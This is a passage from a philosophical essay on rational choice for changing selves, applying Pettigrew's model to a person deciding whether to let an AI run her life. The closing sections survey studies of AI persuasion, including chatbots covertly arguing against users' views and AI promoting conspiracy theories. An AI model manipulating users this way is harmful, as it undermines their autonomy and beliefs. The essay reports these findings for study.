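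The objection is also a problem for Pettigrew's model. If each self gives itself extra weight, the weights change as one self succeeds another, and the person's choices can change too. Two days into police training, Aneri may prefer a future with some autonomy at work, but once she values conformity more, she may prefer one with less. She could then pay to secure autonomy and later pay again to get rid of it.

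Pettigrew begins his reply by disputing Ahmed's assumption that a rational person must discount in the same way from every day. Someone may be far more connected to tomorrow's self on the day their first child is born than on an ordinary day in March, because the memories will last. But he concedes that a person whose days were all alike could discount as Parfit suggests and be exploitable.

His main reply is that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational. Suppose a person's friend has two spare theatre tickets, one for *Hamilton* and one for *In the Heights*. In the morning the person prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little to get it. In the afternoon they prefer *In the Heights* and pay a little to swap. They would have saved their money if they had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if the friend had made an offer only in the morning, that steadier preference would have got them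 the show they actually liked less that morning. No set of preferences would have served them better in every situation.

People whose credences break the laws of probability are also exposed to a sure loss, and they could offer a similar defence, but Pettigrew thinks the critic has a good answer in their case. If we average over all the bets they might face, some set of credences that obeys the laws will do better than theirs however the world turns out. That calculation needs a fixed scale for valuing the winnings, and there is none when preferences change, because the morning self and the afternoon self value the tickets differently.

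This reply seems right for people who have no reason to expect both offers. It is less reassuring for those who do, as people often can when a company charges them both to join and to leave, because they have a practical reason to plan for the switch even if their preferences are perfectly rational. In any case, the money pump doesn't determine how much weight later Mara should have. At most, it would require Mara to choose a set of weights and keep to it for life.

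### Equal weights and alienation

Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix weights for life would be to make them equal. He allows people to do this but denies that they must. Someone may have very little in common with their self of fifty years from now. If they had to count that self as heavily as the present one, their own decisions could come to feel alien. Peter Railton discussed the same complaint about utilitarianism, whose demands can seem unrelated to what people care about.

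Defenders of impartial morality can answer that morality is about going beyond one's own point of view. Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti, and many readers find his appeal to authenticity self-indulgent. Pettigrew says nobody can make that charge against a person who favours their present self. This seems to conflict with his kidnapping example. If the present self decides for other selves who have no say, they could surely call its favouritism self-indulgent too. Alienation is a reason not to require exactly equal weights, but it doesn't show that the present self may take most of the weight.

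### Temporal neutrality

In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick held that a difference in time alone gives people no reason to care more about one moment of their life than another. Thomas Nagel and David Brink later defended related views. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) describes the self-interest theory's version, which tells people to give equal weight to all parts of their future. On this theory, it would be irrational to postpone a pain knowing that this would make it much worse. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Meghan Sullivan's defence of neutrality between times in *Time Biases*. Sullivan prefers to think of a person as a single agent instead of a series of stages, and concludes that people should care as much about their distant future selves as about their present ones. The reviewer complains that both models assume identity stays constant for some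 time, when a person may change gradually.

Much of this debate is about welfare. A neutral person counts a headache in ten years as heavily as a headache today. Giving equal weight to later *values* is a further step, because someone could care equally about every part of their life while judging all of it by their current values. *Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) comes closer to this by describing a prudent life as one that best coordinates and satisfies a person's past, present and future desires.

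Counting past selves is controversial even among people who are neutral between present and future. *Prudence and past selves* (2017) treats it as a platitude that present and future matter equally, but finds it less clear what prudence demands regarding past selves. Mara's decision can depend on whether past selves count. Suppose she is in her fifties and has one self per decade, with four still to come. If she gives equal weight to her present and later selves, the later ones together get 4/5. Delegating is then worth (2 + 4 × 10)/5 = 8.4, and she should delegate. If she also counts her selves from her twenties, thirties and forties, the later selves' share falls to 1/2, and delegating is worth 6, the same as keeping control.

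Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, also holds that a self's place in time makes no difference to its moral worth, but she draws a different conclusion. The present self has more power only because it comes first, and she thinks this gives it no right to stop a later self from living by its own principles. A teenager who wants to be a professional athlete should therefore get a broader education alongside the training, in case she later wants another career. On Viganò's view, people must protect what any way of life would need, such as health, income and the freedom to think critically, but they needn't keep every option open.

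Viganò's theory gives later Mara equal standing, but that standing limits the choice instead of serving as a weight in an average. If permanent delegation would leave later Mara unable to change course, that would count against delegating even if *k* were very high. The limit is not quite a veto, because Viganò allows weightier moral considerations to override the duty.

### The present-aim view

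On the present-aim view, what a person has most reason to do depends on what they want now. Parfit used it to challenge people who think it rational to favour oneself over others but irrational to favour the present over the future. In *incompletely relative rationality* (2005), a discussion of his argument on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, one commenter objects that a person will eventually be their future self but will never be anyone else. Another replies that this only restates the difference between times and people, without showing why the difference between people should matter more. The first commenter also notes that many people ignore their future welfare by drinking when they know they will have a hangover, and suggests that calling them all irrational demands too much.

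On this view, later Mara gets no separate weight. Mara's present utility of 2 for the delegated life already reflects whatever concern she has for her later self. Since 2 is less than 6, she should keep control.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also questions whether a person using Pettigrew's model could separate the weights from the utilities. In its example, Bob might become a happy conspiracy theorist. His present utilities would seem to include how much he wants that future self's happiness to count, so it is unclear how he could set the weights separately.

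Mara could count her concern for her later self twice. Suppose she values the delegated life at 0 for its own sake, but raises this to 2 because she wants her later self to be content. With equal weights and a *k* of 10, delegating is worth 6. If she removes her concern for her later self before averaging, it is worth 5. The lower figure is the correct one for the model, but few people could say how much of their attitude to a future life comes from sympathy for the person who will live it.

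### Bykvist on the life one actually leads

Bykvist holds that prudence depends on how a person feels about a life while leading it. Mara is not yet leading a life run by the AI when she values it at 2. On the most direct reading, later Mara therefore gets all or nearly all of the weight, so delegating is worth close to 10 and is the prudent choice.

On a looser reading, Mara is already leading whichever life she goes on to have, because her present decade is part of it. Bykvist's principle then adds nothing to Pettigrew's formula and gives no particular weight to later Mara.

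A later paper favours the direct reading. Bykvist, in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, sets out a person's attitudes in a table, or "attitudinal matrix", with the periods of a life on one side and the times at which the person judges them on the other. The diagonal shows how the person feels about each period while living through it, and the constraint he calls "diagonalism" gives these entries a special role. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, uses the same table to argue against diagonalism and explain away its appeal.

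A rule that gives later Mara all the weight would also require Aneri to join the police for a very slight improvement in fit, a result Pettigrew has already rejected.

### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that what is rational for someone at a given time depends only on their mental states at that time. On his view, their beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes. This supports Pettigrew's reply to Ahmed, because the fault a money pump exposes is in a pattern of choices across several selves, each of whom may be choosing rationally.

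However, it doesn't support a rational requirement to average. Later Mara is in much the same position as another person whose life Mara's choice will affect. Mara may care about later Mara as she would about a close friend, and morality may require her to. But if she doesn't care, later Mara's weight is zero on rational grounds alone.

### Where the permissive view leaves Mara

Suppose Mara accepts Pettigrew's account and sets her weights by connectedness. She has one present self and four later ones, and she gives each later self half the weight of the self before it. The later selves together get about 48% of the total weight, so delegating is worth 5.87 and she should keep control. If she instead gives each later self 60% of the weight of the self before it, the later selves get about 57%, so delegating is worth 6.53 and she should delegate.

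The account gives her no way to determine which rate is right, or how to turn shared memories and beliefs into a percentage. She could also set connectedness aside and divide the weight equally. Pettigrew says the duties to other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room", and Burri's complaint about practical guidance is strongest here.

The account helps Mara in some cases. If *k* were 6.5, even an equal division among her present and later selves would give the later ones less than the 89% or so of the weight they would need. But when *k* is 10, she can defend weights on either side of the threshold.

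## What changes when the chosen option also produces the later preferences?

Mara's choice affects *k*, and so does the way the AI runs her life after she delegates. So far she has only had to decide how much weight her later values deserve, as though *k* were independent of both.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, distinguishes changes of value by their speed and cause. A serious diagnosis can change someone's values abruptly and without any choice on their part. A police recruit's values shift gradually because of a job they chose, and Mara's would probably shift the same way. The research Pettigrew relies on suggests that police training itself causes the change, although people who already value conformity might be more likely to join. If the training does cause it, people can partly choose their future utilities by choosing where to work and live.

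### The Stoic objection

Pettigrew argues that this ability creates a problem for anyone who gives all their selves equal weight. He calls it the Stoic objection, after the advice to change your desires when you can't change the world. Suppose someone has one past, one present and one later self, and the first two value life in their society at *m*. They can't improve the society, but they could train themselves to like it, so that their later self would value the same life at a higher number, *n*. With equal weights, doing nothing is worth *m* and training themselves is worth (2*m* + *n*)/3, which is more than *m*. They should therefore train themselves, even if the society is authoritarian or misogynist.

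The result is worse if they could improve the society instead. Say their activism would make it less oppressive and leave their values alone:

| | Past self | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the oppression | *m* | *m* | *k* |
| Reduce the oppression | *n* | *n* | *n* |

Here *m* is less than *n*, and *n* is less than *k*. Reducing the oppression is worth *n*. Adapting to it is worth (2*m* + *k*)/3, which is more than *n* when

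*k* > 3*n* − 2*m*.

If *m* is 2 and *n* is 6, the threshold is 14. An activist who could learn to assign the oppressive society a value of 15 should therefore give up activism and learn to like that society. Pettigrew finds conclusions of this kind unpalatable in many cases and monstrous in others.

The exception for morally abhorrent values could remove all weight from a later self who came to approve of oppression, but it doesn't cover milder cases. We may still accuse someone of selling out if they adapt to surroundings that are merely very different from the ones they now value. If they could drop their old values so easily, we might doubt that they ever really held them. Pettigrew adds that our disapproval seems to grow with the distance between the old and new values.

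Mara's numbers are the same as the activist's. If she has one past self who shares her present values, and she gives all three selves equal weight, she should delegate once *k* is above 14. This result doesn't require anything about the delegated life to be abhorrent.

### Being glad afterwards

People often defend a choice by saying they will be glad they made it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. This reasoning seems good here, but it goes wrong in other cases.

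In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived in three months would face no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having them to having any other, so she will be glad she did it, but her future gladness is a bad reason to conceive now.

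Harman argues that an attachment can make a preference reasonable later without making it reasonable now. She rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, under which someone who reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference in future, and to be no worse placed to judge, should have that preference already. Her counterexample is a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a child. The girl can foresee that she would love her child and would reasonably be glad to have had him. But she doesn't love him yet, and her life will go much better if she waits.

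Another of Harman's cases is closer to Mara's. Someone is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. They don't mind being lazy and they like challenging authority, but the army would make them tough and respectful, and they would come to value those traits. Harman thinks their future gladness is a poor reason to enlist, though she admits this is less obvious than in the other cases.

She still thinks the reasoning is usually sound. If working on a paper makes things go better, that is why the writer will be glad they worked and also why they should work, so the expected gladness is good evidence about what to do. It is not good evidence if it would come from misleading information or would be unreasonable, as with a drug that made someone happy with terrible decisions. The same is true if it would come from a new attachment, or from being unable to identify with the person one would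 otherwise have become. Several of these exceptions could apply to Mara. If the AI would make her glad however well or badly it ran her life, her gladness would not be evidence about whether to delegate.

### What the model compares instead

Pettigrew goes further than Harman and calls this kind of reasoning always deeply mistaken. The reasoning leaves out the person's present utilities and compares the wrong things. Asking whether Mara will be glad means asking whether her AI-shaped self will prefer the delegated life to an independent one. The model instead compares how much that self values the delegated life with how much an independent Mara would value independence.

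Suppose the AI made her dislike independence without making her life much better. She would then value the delegated life at 3 and independence at 0. She would be glad she had delegated, but delegating would be worth at most 3 under any weights, while keeping control is worth 6. In this model, then, an AI can't make delegating the better choice just by making her value the alternatives less.

The model also handles a case that Harman uses against choosing whatever one would be most glad about. A mother of four is just managing to combine work and family, and a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would find the thought of life without them unbearable. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad that she hadn't. Say that with five children she would value her life at 5 and the alternative at −20. With four, she would value her life at 8 and the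 alternative at 3. Her gladness is the gap between the two values, which is 25 with five children and 5 with four. But the model compares the values she would give the life she actually had, 5 and 8, so on her later values she should stop at four.

The conclusion about Deborah is less secure. Pettigrew assumes that her later self would value whichever child she had equally, so her present preference for waiting determines the result. Suppose that value is 10, and that her present self values conceiving now at 2 and waiting at 8. If both selves get equal weight, conceiving now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 9. But if the sick child's needs created a stronger bond, and she came to value that life at 20, conceiving now would be worth 11. She should then conceive now according to the model, even though the argument that she should do so because she'll be glad fails under it.

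This is possible because Harman and Pettigrew use later preferences differently. For Harman, a later preference is evidence about which option is better, so anything that makes it unreliable weakens the case for that option. In Pettigrew's model, later utilities are part of what makes an option better for the person. Learning that an AI produced Mara's later contentment might make it worthless as evidence, but *k* would stay the same. Harman notes in passing that someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfied desires would also reject her view that later gladness is only evidence.

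One could instead ignore any preference that will exist only if the person makes the choice it supports. Harman discusses a rule like this, which Caspar Hare had pressed her to consider. It would settle Mara's decision, since only her present value of 2 for the delegated life would remain. But it would also stop prospective parents from counting the love they would feel for their child. Harman objects that the rule may miss some bad "I'll be glad" reasoning, in cases where the later preference would exist whatever the person did.

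### Self-reinforcing choices

If *k* is 10 and her AI-shaped self would still value independence at 6, Mara faces what philosophers call a self-reinforcing choice. Whichever option she takes, she will end up thinking it was the better one. *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015) examines theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what they believe they will do. On such a theory, delegating might be the right choice for Mara simply because she expects to delegate. Pettigrew's formula avoids this in her case because it calculates each option's value on the supposition that she takes it, regardless of which one she expects to take.

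Other choices are self-frustrating, because the person will come to prefer whatever they turned down. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Pettigrew thinks neither sort of choice raises a special problem for his model, because its formula leaves out what a self thinks of any history other than its own.

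This has the awkward consequence that Mara can be required to delegate even when no self in either history prefers the delegated life. Suppose the AI made her more cheerful about everything, so that she would value the delegated life at 8 and independence at 12. Her present self prefers independence, and her AI-shaped self would wish she had kept it. If she keeps control, her later selves will be glad that she did. But if her AI-shaped self has more than two-thirds of the weight, delegating is worth more than 6 and she should do it.

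Pettigrew accepts a result of this kind in a milder case. A reader is indifferent between two novels but knows that, whichever they read, they will later prefer to have read the one about a large group of friends. Pettigrew thinks they should read the other one, because they will be happier with it than they would have been with the novel about friends. On his view, a person can prefer the world that another choice would have produced without thinking they should have made that choice. This seems reasonable for novels, where the reader has no preference beforehand. It is harder to accept when the person objects both before and after, and the higher utility comes from a change of mood.

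### How far a fixed weight protects Mara

The earlier threshold for the weight also gives a threshold for *k*. If Mara's AI-shaped selves have a total weight of *w*, and the rest goes to selves who value the delegated life at 2, delegating is better than keeping control when

*k* > (6 − 2(1 − *w*)) / *w*.

Pettigrew doesn't apply his model to AI, and the calculations for Mara are not his. Cutting the weight from 1/10 to 1/100 raises the threshold for *k* from 42 to 402. But an AI whose objective rewarded high satisfaction later could raise *k* above any such threshold, if Mara's psychology allowed it.

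A fixed weight would therefore protect Mara only if *k* had an upper limit. If *k* could never be above 12, for example, she should keep control at any weight below 0.4. The earlier example of matching intervals implied a ceiling of 12, because her highest possible score converts to 12. But that ceiling depended on comparisons her later self would help make, and other answers could have put it at 30 or 300. There may well be a limit to how much anyone can value a life, but the model doesn't include one, and Mara would have to know roughly what the limit was before choosing a weight.

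### Less weight for more distant values

Pettigrew's remedy is to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's, so the weight depends on the later values. Only values that bear on the decision should count when measuring closeness. A later self's strange views about George Eliot becoming prime minister in the 2020s, for example, are no reason to discount their views on careers. He proposes comparing utilities only for states that the person thinks have some chance of occurring, given the available options.

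For Mara, those states include both the delegated life and the independent one. If her AI-shaped self still valued independence at 6, the two selves would differ only about the delegated life, and the distance between them would be *k* − 2, or 8 when *k* is 10. If the AI also reduced the value she placed on independence from 6 to 0, the straight-line distance would rise to 10. Her later self would then get less weight, which would weaken the case for delegating.

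Pettigrew supports the remedy with a story from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates and, as a socialist, wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he does ask her to revoke the document.

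Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. There are exceptions when something clouds the recipient's judgement, as when a smoker begs for a cigarette after making a friend promise to withhold them. But the middle-aged nobleman is thinking clearly. Parfit says the wife may still regard herself as bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and sees the husband who now wants to release her as a later self. Pettigrew infers that connectedness depends partly on shared values, as well as shared memories and beliefs.

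The story gives some support to that inference, but it is mainly about loyalty and promises. Our sympathy for the socialist may also affect our reaction. A young landlord might instead be afraid of becoming generous and make his wife promise to stop him giving anything away. His values would change just as much, but far fewer readers would want her to keep the promise.

### Fernando's pension

Pettigrew applies the remedy to Fernando, who can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but will later want to keep the money. Unlike Mara, Fernando can't affect his later values, only what happens to the money. The table of his utilities in the 2018 draft has misprints, but the formulas that follow it imply this pattern:

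| | Past self | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt in | *m* | *m* | *n* |
| Opt out | *k* | *k* | *l* |

His past and present selves prefer to opt in, so *m* is greater than *k*. His later self prefers to have opted out, so *l* is greater than *n*. These letters are unrelated to Mara's numbers.

Suppose *m* is 8, *k* is 4 and *n* is 3. If Fernando gives his later self a weight of 1/4 because they will share few memories, he should opt out once *l* is above 15. Pettigrew thinks Fernando shouldn't give in just because his later self feels more strongly in the opposite direction. If the weight depends on how far apart the two selves' values are, a rise in *l* strengthens the case for opting out but also reduces the later self's weight. Pettigrew says these two effects "balance out", so Fernando still opts in.

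But this doesn't follow from the weight falling. If the later self's utility doubles and its weight falls by only a tenth, its influence on the decision grows. Pettigrew needs the weight to fall quickly enough to prevent this, and he doesn't say how quickly that is.

### How fast must the weight fall?

The distance between Mara's present and later values is *d* = *k* − 2. Delegating is worth 2 + *wd*, so she should delegate when *wd*, the weight multiplied by the distance, is more than 4. A rule protects her however high *k* goes only if it keeps *wd* at 4 or less at every distance.

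Here are two invented rules for testing the idea. Both give her AI-shaped selves half the weight when the distance is zero, and less as it grows:

- On the slow rule, *w* = 0.5 / (1 + *d*/16).
- On the fast rule, *w* = 0.5 × e^(−*d*/16), where e is about 2.718.

They have very different results:

| *k* | Distance | Weight, slow rule | Value of delegating, slow rule | Weight, fast rule | Value of delegating, fast rule |
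|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.33 | 4.67 | 0.30 | 4.43 |
| 18 | 16 | 0.25 | 6.00 | 0.18 | 4.94 |
| 50 | 48 | 0.125 | 8.00 | 0.025 | 3.19 |
| 402 | 400 | 0.019 | 9.69 | almost 0 | 2.00 |

Under the slow rule, the product of weight and distance is 8*d*/(16 + *d*). This exceeds 4 when *d* exceeds 16, so Mara should delegate if *k* is above 18. As *d* grows, the weight shrinks but the product keeps rising towards 8, so she should still delegate to an AI that could raise her later utility without limit.

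Under the fast rule, the product peaks at about 2.94 when *d* is 16. Delegating is never worth more than about 4.94, so Mara should always keep control. If the AI made her extremely enthusiastic about the delegated life, that would only reduce the influence of her enthusiasm.

The rules also give different results for Fernando. If *l* is 54, the slow rule gives his later self a weight of about 0.12, enough to make him opt out. The fast rule gives it about 0.02, so he opts in. With these numbers, Pettigrew's claim that the effects balance out is true only under the fast rule.

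An exponential formula isn't enough by itself. If the fast rule used *d*/32 instead of *d*/16, Mara should delegate whenever *k* was between roughly 14 and 70. The AI would then do best by changing her values a lot, but not too much. If the slow rule used *d*/8, the product would approach 4 without reaching it, and she should always keep control.

The number of later selves also matters. Suppose Mara has one present self and four later ones, and applies the discount to each separately, so that each later self gets e^(−*d*/16) times the present self's weight. If *k* is 10 for all of them, the later selves together have about 71% of the total weight, and delegating is worth about 7.7. A discount that would protect her from one later self can fail when there are several, so she would have to limit their combined weight to stay protected.

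### The cost to learning and moral growth

A rule based on distance gives the same weight to a good change of values as to a bad one. *k* might reach 18 because the AI left Mara time for music and friends and she learned to appreciate both. Or it might reach 18 because the AI gradually wore down her ambitions until she was happy with very little. Under the fast rule, her later selves get a weight of 0.18 and she should refuse in both cases.

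The same rule would forbid choices that most of us admire. Suppose someone looks down on the people of a neighbouring country and must decide whether to spend their life there. They value life there at 2 and staying at home at 6, but living there would cure their prejudice, and they would then value life there at 18. On the fast rule, they should stay at home. Burri's review makes a similar point with Fernanda, whose later preference for charity seems morally better than her present preference for portraits.

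The fast rule would also reverse Pettigrew's own verdict on adoption. In that example, parenthood was worth 8 by present values and 128 by later ones, and a child-free life was worth 12. The fast rule gives the future parent about 0.0003 of the weight, which makes adopting worth about 8.03, so under this rule the person should stay child-free.

No other rule based only on distance would fix this. The person deciding about adoption and Mara would each have to accept a life they now value at 4 less than the alternative. The future parent's values are 120 away from the present ones. Any rule that gives the parent enough weight to justify adopting also gives Mara's AI-shaped selves enough weight to justify delegating when *k* is 122. Anyone who wants to approve of the adoption and reject the delegation needs some other difference between the two cases, such as the AI's part in producing the values.

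Parfit partly answers the worry about growth. He argues that if a person expects to become wiser and can predict a particular change of mind, they have in effect already changed their mind, because to think the later view is better justified is to hold it now. If Mara already believes that a life with more music would be better, her present utilities should reflect that, so they differ less from her later ones and there is less to discount. The reply doesn't help with changes that she expects to be improvements but can't yet describe. For example, she may trust a good teacher to improve her taste without knowing what she will come to like.

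Parfit also gives a reason to discount some later values that doesn't depend on distance. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotion, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If the young man thinks those later values are worthless, Parfit says, it would be irrational to give them the same weight as his present ones. This reason applies to ideals, which a person can regard as more or less justified, but has less force for tastes. Someone who will one day prefer gardening to dancing needn't think that either preference is a mistake, however large the change. Mara would probably change in both ways, and a single measure of distance wouldn't distinguish between them.

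Sometimes people want their values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he could value frivolity a little more. He could get there by spending time with his friend Gail, who seems to have the balance right. A rule based on distance would give the more relaxed Giang less weight because he had changed in the way Giang wanted. The discount would be small here, but it would grow with the size of the improvement.

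### Distance measured from each new self

The remedy also becomes weaker if each self measures distance from its own values. Suppose Mara can delegate in four permanent stages, handing over her money first, then her work, her social life and finally her daily routine. Her present self values each further stage at 1 less than the one before. Each time she moves on a stage, though, she comes to value her new situation at 2 more than she had valued the old one:

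| Stage | Value to Mara's present self | Value to the self living at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0: full control | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 4: full delegation | 2 | 14 |

If she considers full delegation as one decision, the distance is 12. Under the fast rule, her later self then has a weight of 0.24, so delegating is worth about 4.8 and she refuses.

Suppose she takes one stage at a time and considers only the next self. Stage 1 is worth 5 to her now and would be worth 8 after the change, so the distance is only 3 and the next self gets a weight of 0.41. Moving is then worth about 6.2 and staying is worth 6, so she moves. At stage 1, staying is worth 8 to her and stage 2 is worth 7, but stage 2 would be worth 10 after she moved. The distance is 3 again and moving is worth about 8.2, so she moves again. After four such decisions she has delegated everything,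 although by the same rule she should refuse full delegation when she considers it as a single choice.

Transferring weight from her present self to her past selves would not stop her either. If each past self also values every further stage at 1 less than the one before, her past selves object to each move exactly as much as her present self does. Only giving her next self less weight would stop her.

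In his paper on nudging, Pettigrew uses an analogy with choosing for other people to defend letting each self set its own weights. Someone choosing for others should consider what they want, but doesn't have to consider how they would weigh everyone's wants. By the same reasoning, Mara at stage 2 can measure distance from her own values and ignore how Mara at stage 0 would have measured it.

Philosophers who study temptation have proposed ways to deal with similar sequences. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that after logging on they will want to stay for half an hour. A sophisticated chooser predicts this and doesn't log on. If Mara could predict that each move would lead to the next, she could treat accepting stage 1 as accepting full delegation, and refuse. But she would have to foresee the whole sequence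 at stage 1, and an offer to manage her bills may not look like a step toward full delegation.

The person tempted by social media could instead install an app that logs them off after five minutes. Mara could similarly arrange now for someone else to block any move beyond stage 1. The Russian nobleman did much the same by relying on his wife, who could keep judging by the ideals he held when she made her promise. Without such a person, Mara would decide about stage 2 when she already valued stage 1 at 8.

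## Do AI systems change what people prefer?

The figures for Mara's *k* so far, which range from 3 to 402, have been assumptions. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI can change people, but they measure different kinds of change. A change in what Mara enjoys or cares about would alter *k*, but a change in her opinions might not. A change in how close she feels to her later self could alter her weights instead.

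### Change without AI

Pettigrew draws on research by Anat Bardi and colleagues to discuss police recruits and emigrants whose values shift. These recruits and emigrants are the closest human parallel to Mara. Joining the police or moving abroad changes much of a person's daily life for years.

People often change their answers to the same question over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they drank. The results cover 404 people who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, most often when some features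 favoured one patient and some the other.

Some of this was more than carelessness. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, the models matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they valued, or getting tired and looking for a shortcut, and their choices alone can't show which. Likewise, if Mara began choosing differently after a month with the AI, her choices alone wouldn't show whether she had new values or had just stopped thinking as hard.

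### Opinions

Most experiments on AI influence measure political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

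The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had three weeks' notice, paid research time and cash prizes to compete for. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group who had chatted about something non-political. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted the change in opinion, and false claims were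 about as persuasive as true ones.

This makes the result less relevant to *k* than it seems, because Pettigrew's formula counts only a later self's utilities. If the AI told Mara a hundred things about the benefits of a managed life and she came to support delegation for everyone, she might have new beliefs about what delegation leads to but still care about exactly the same things. Ratings of a policy can't distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in utilities, but since the effect depends so heavily on the number of factual claims, it probably works largely by changing beliefs.

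Behaviour might be a better guide to what people value. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the conversations that change attitudes most don't necessarily change behaviour most, so a shift on a rating scale is weak evidence of how someone will act.

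Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

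These people had one conversation, or a few, with a stranger. Mara would deal with the same AI every day, and it could try to persuade her without telling her. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to Mara's situation, with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

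The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument.

This is less reassuring for Mara than for people who use a chatbot to draft emails, because she would give up some of the control that protected them. Her AI could bring up any subject, choose her news and decide which of her friends she saw most often.

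Tadepalli (2026) raises a broader doubt in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in real life. But political campaigns have to compete for a few minutes of a voter's attention, while an AI that ran someone's life would already have that person's attention.

Two other results suggest limits on what an AI could do by argument. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no evidence that they could make people more confident. If the same were true of Mara's attitude to her own life, the AI might more easily make her doubt the value of independence than make her love being managed, and those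 doubts would not raise *k*.

The other limit is that people can change back. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, depending on its instructions. Later corrections reversed the beliefs it had induced, and telling it to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Both remedies need someone outside the conversation to correct the person or write the AI's instructions. Mara might have nobody to do either after a permanent delegation.

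### Tastes

A change in taste counts directly towards *k*. If Mara comes to love the food the AI orders for her, her later self really values that part of her life more.

Villiger explains why a film recommender that keeps showing the same type of film might change a viewer's taste. Looking for the best film takes time, so a sensible viewer accepts one that is good enough, usually one of those recommended. He cites an estimate that about 75% of what people watch on Netflix comes from its recommendations. Psychologists have also found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere exposure effect). A viewer who keeps accepting a certain type of film may therefore come to prefer it.

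Each step of Villiger's argument is plausible, but Villiger doesn't test it with an experiment. A viewer who watches more thrillers each month may be acquiring a taste for them, or the recommender may be detecting a taste they already had. To tell these apart, researchers would have to assign recommendations at random and later measure what people chose with the recommender switched off. Even a clear result about films would be weak evidence about the size of *k*, because someone can learn to enjoy thrillers without changing their mind about who should make the decisions in their life.

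### Moral judgements

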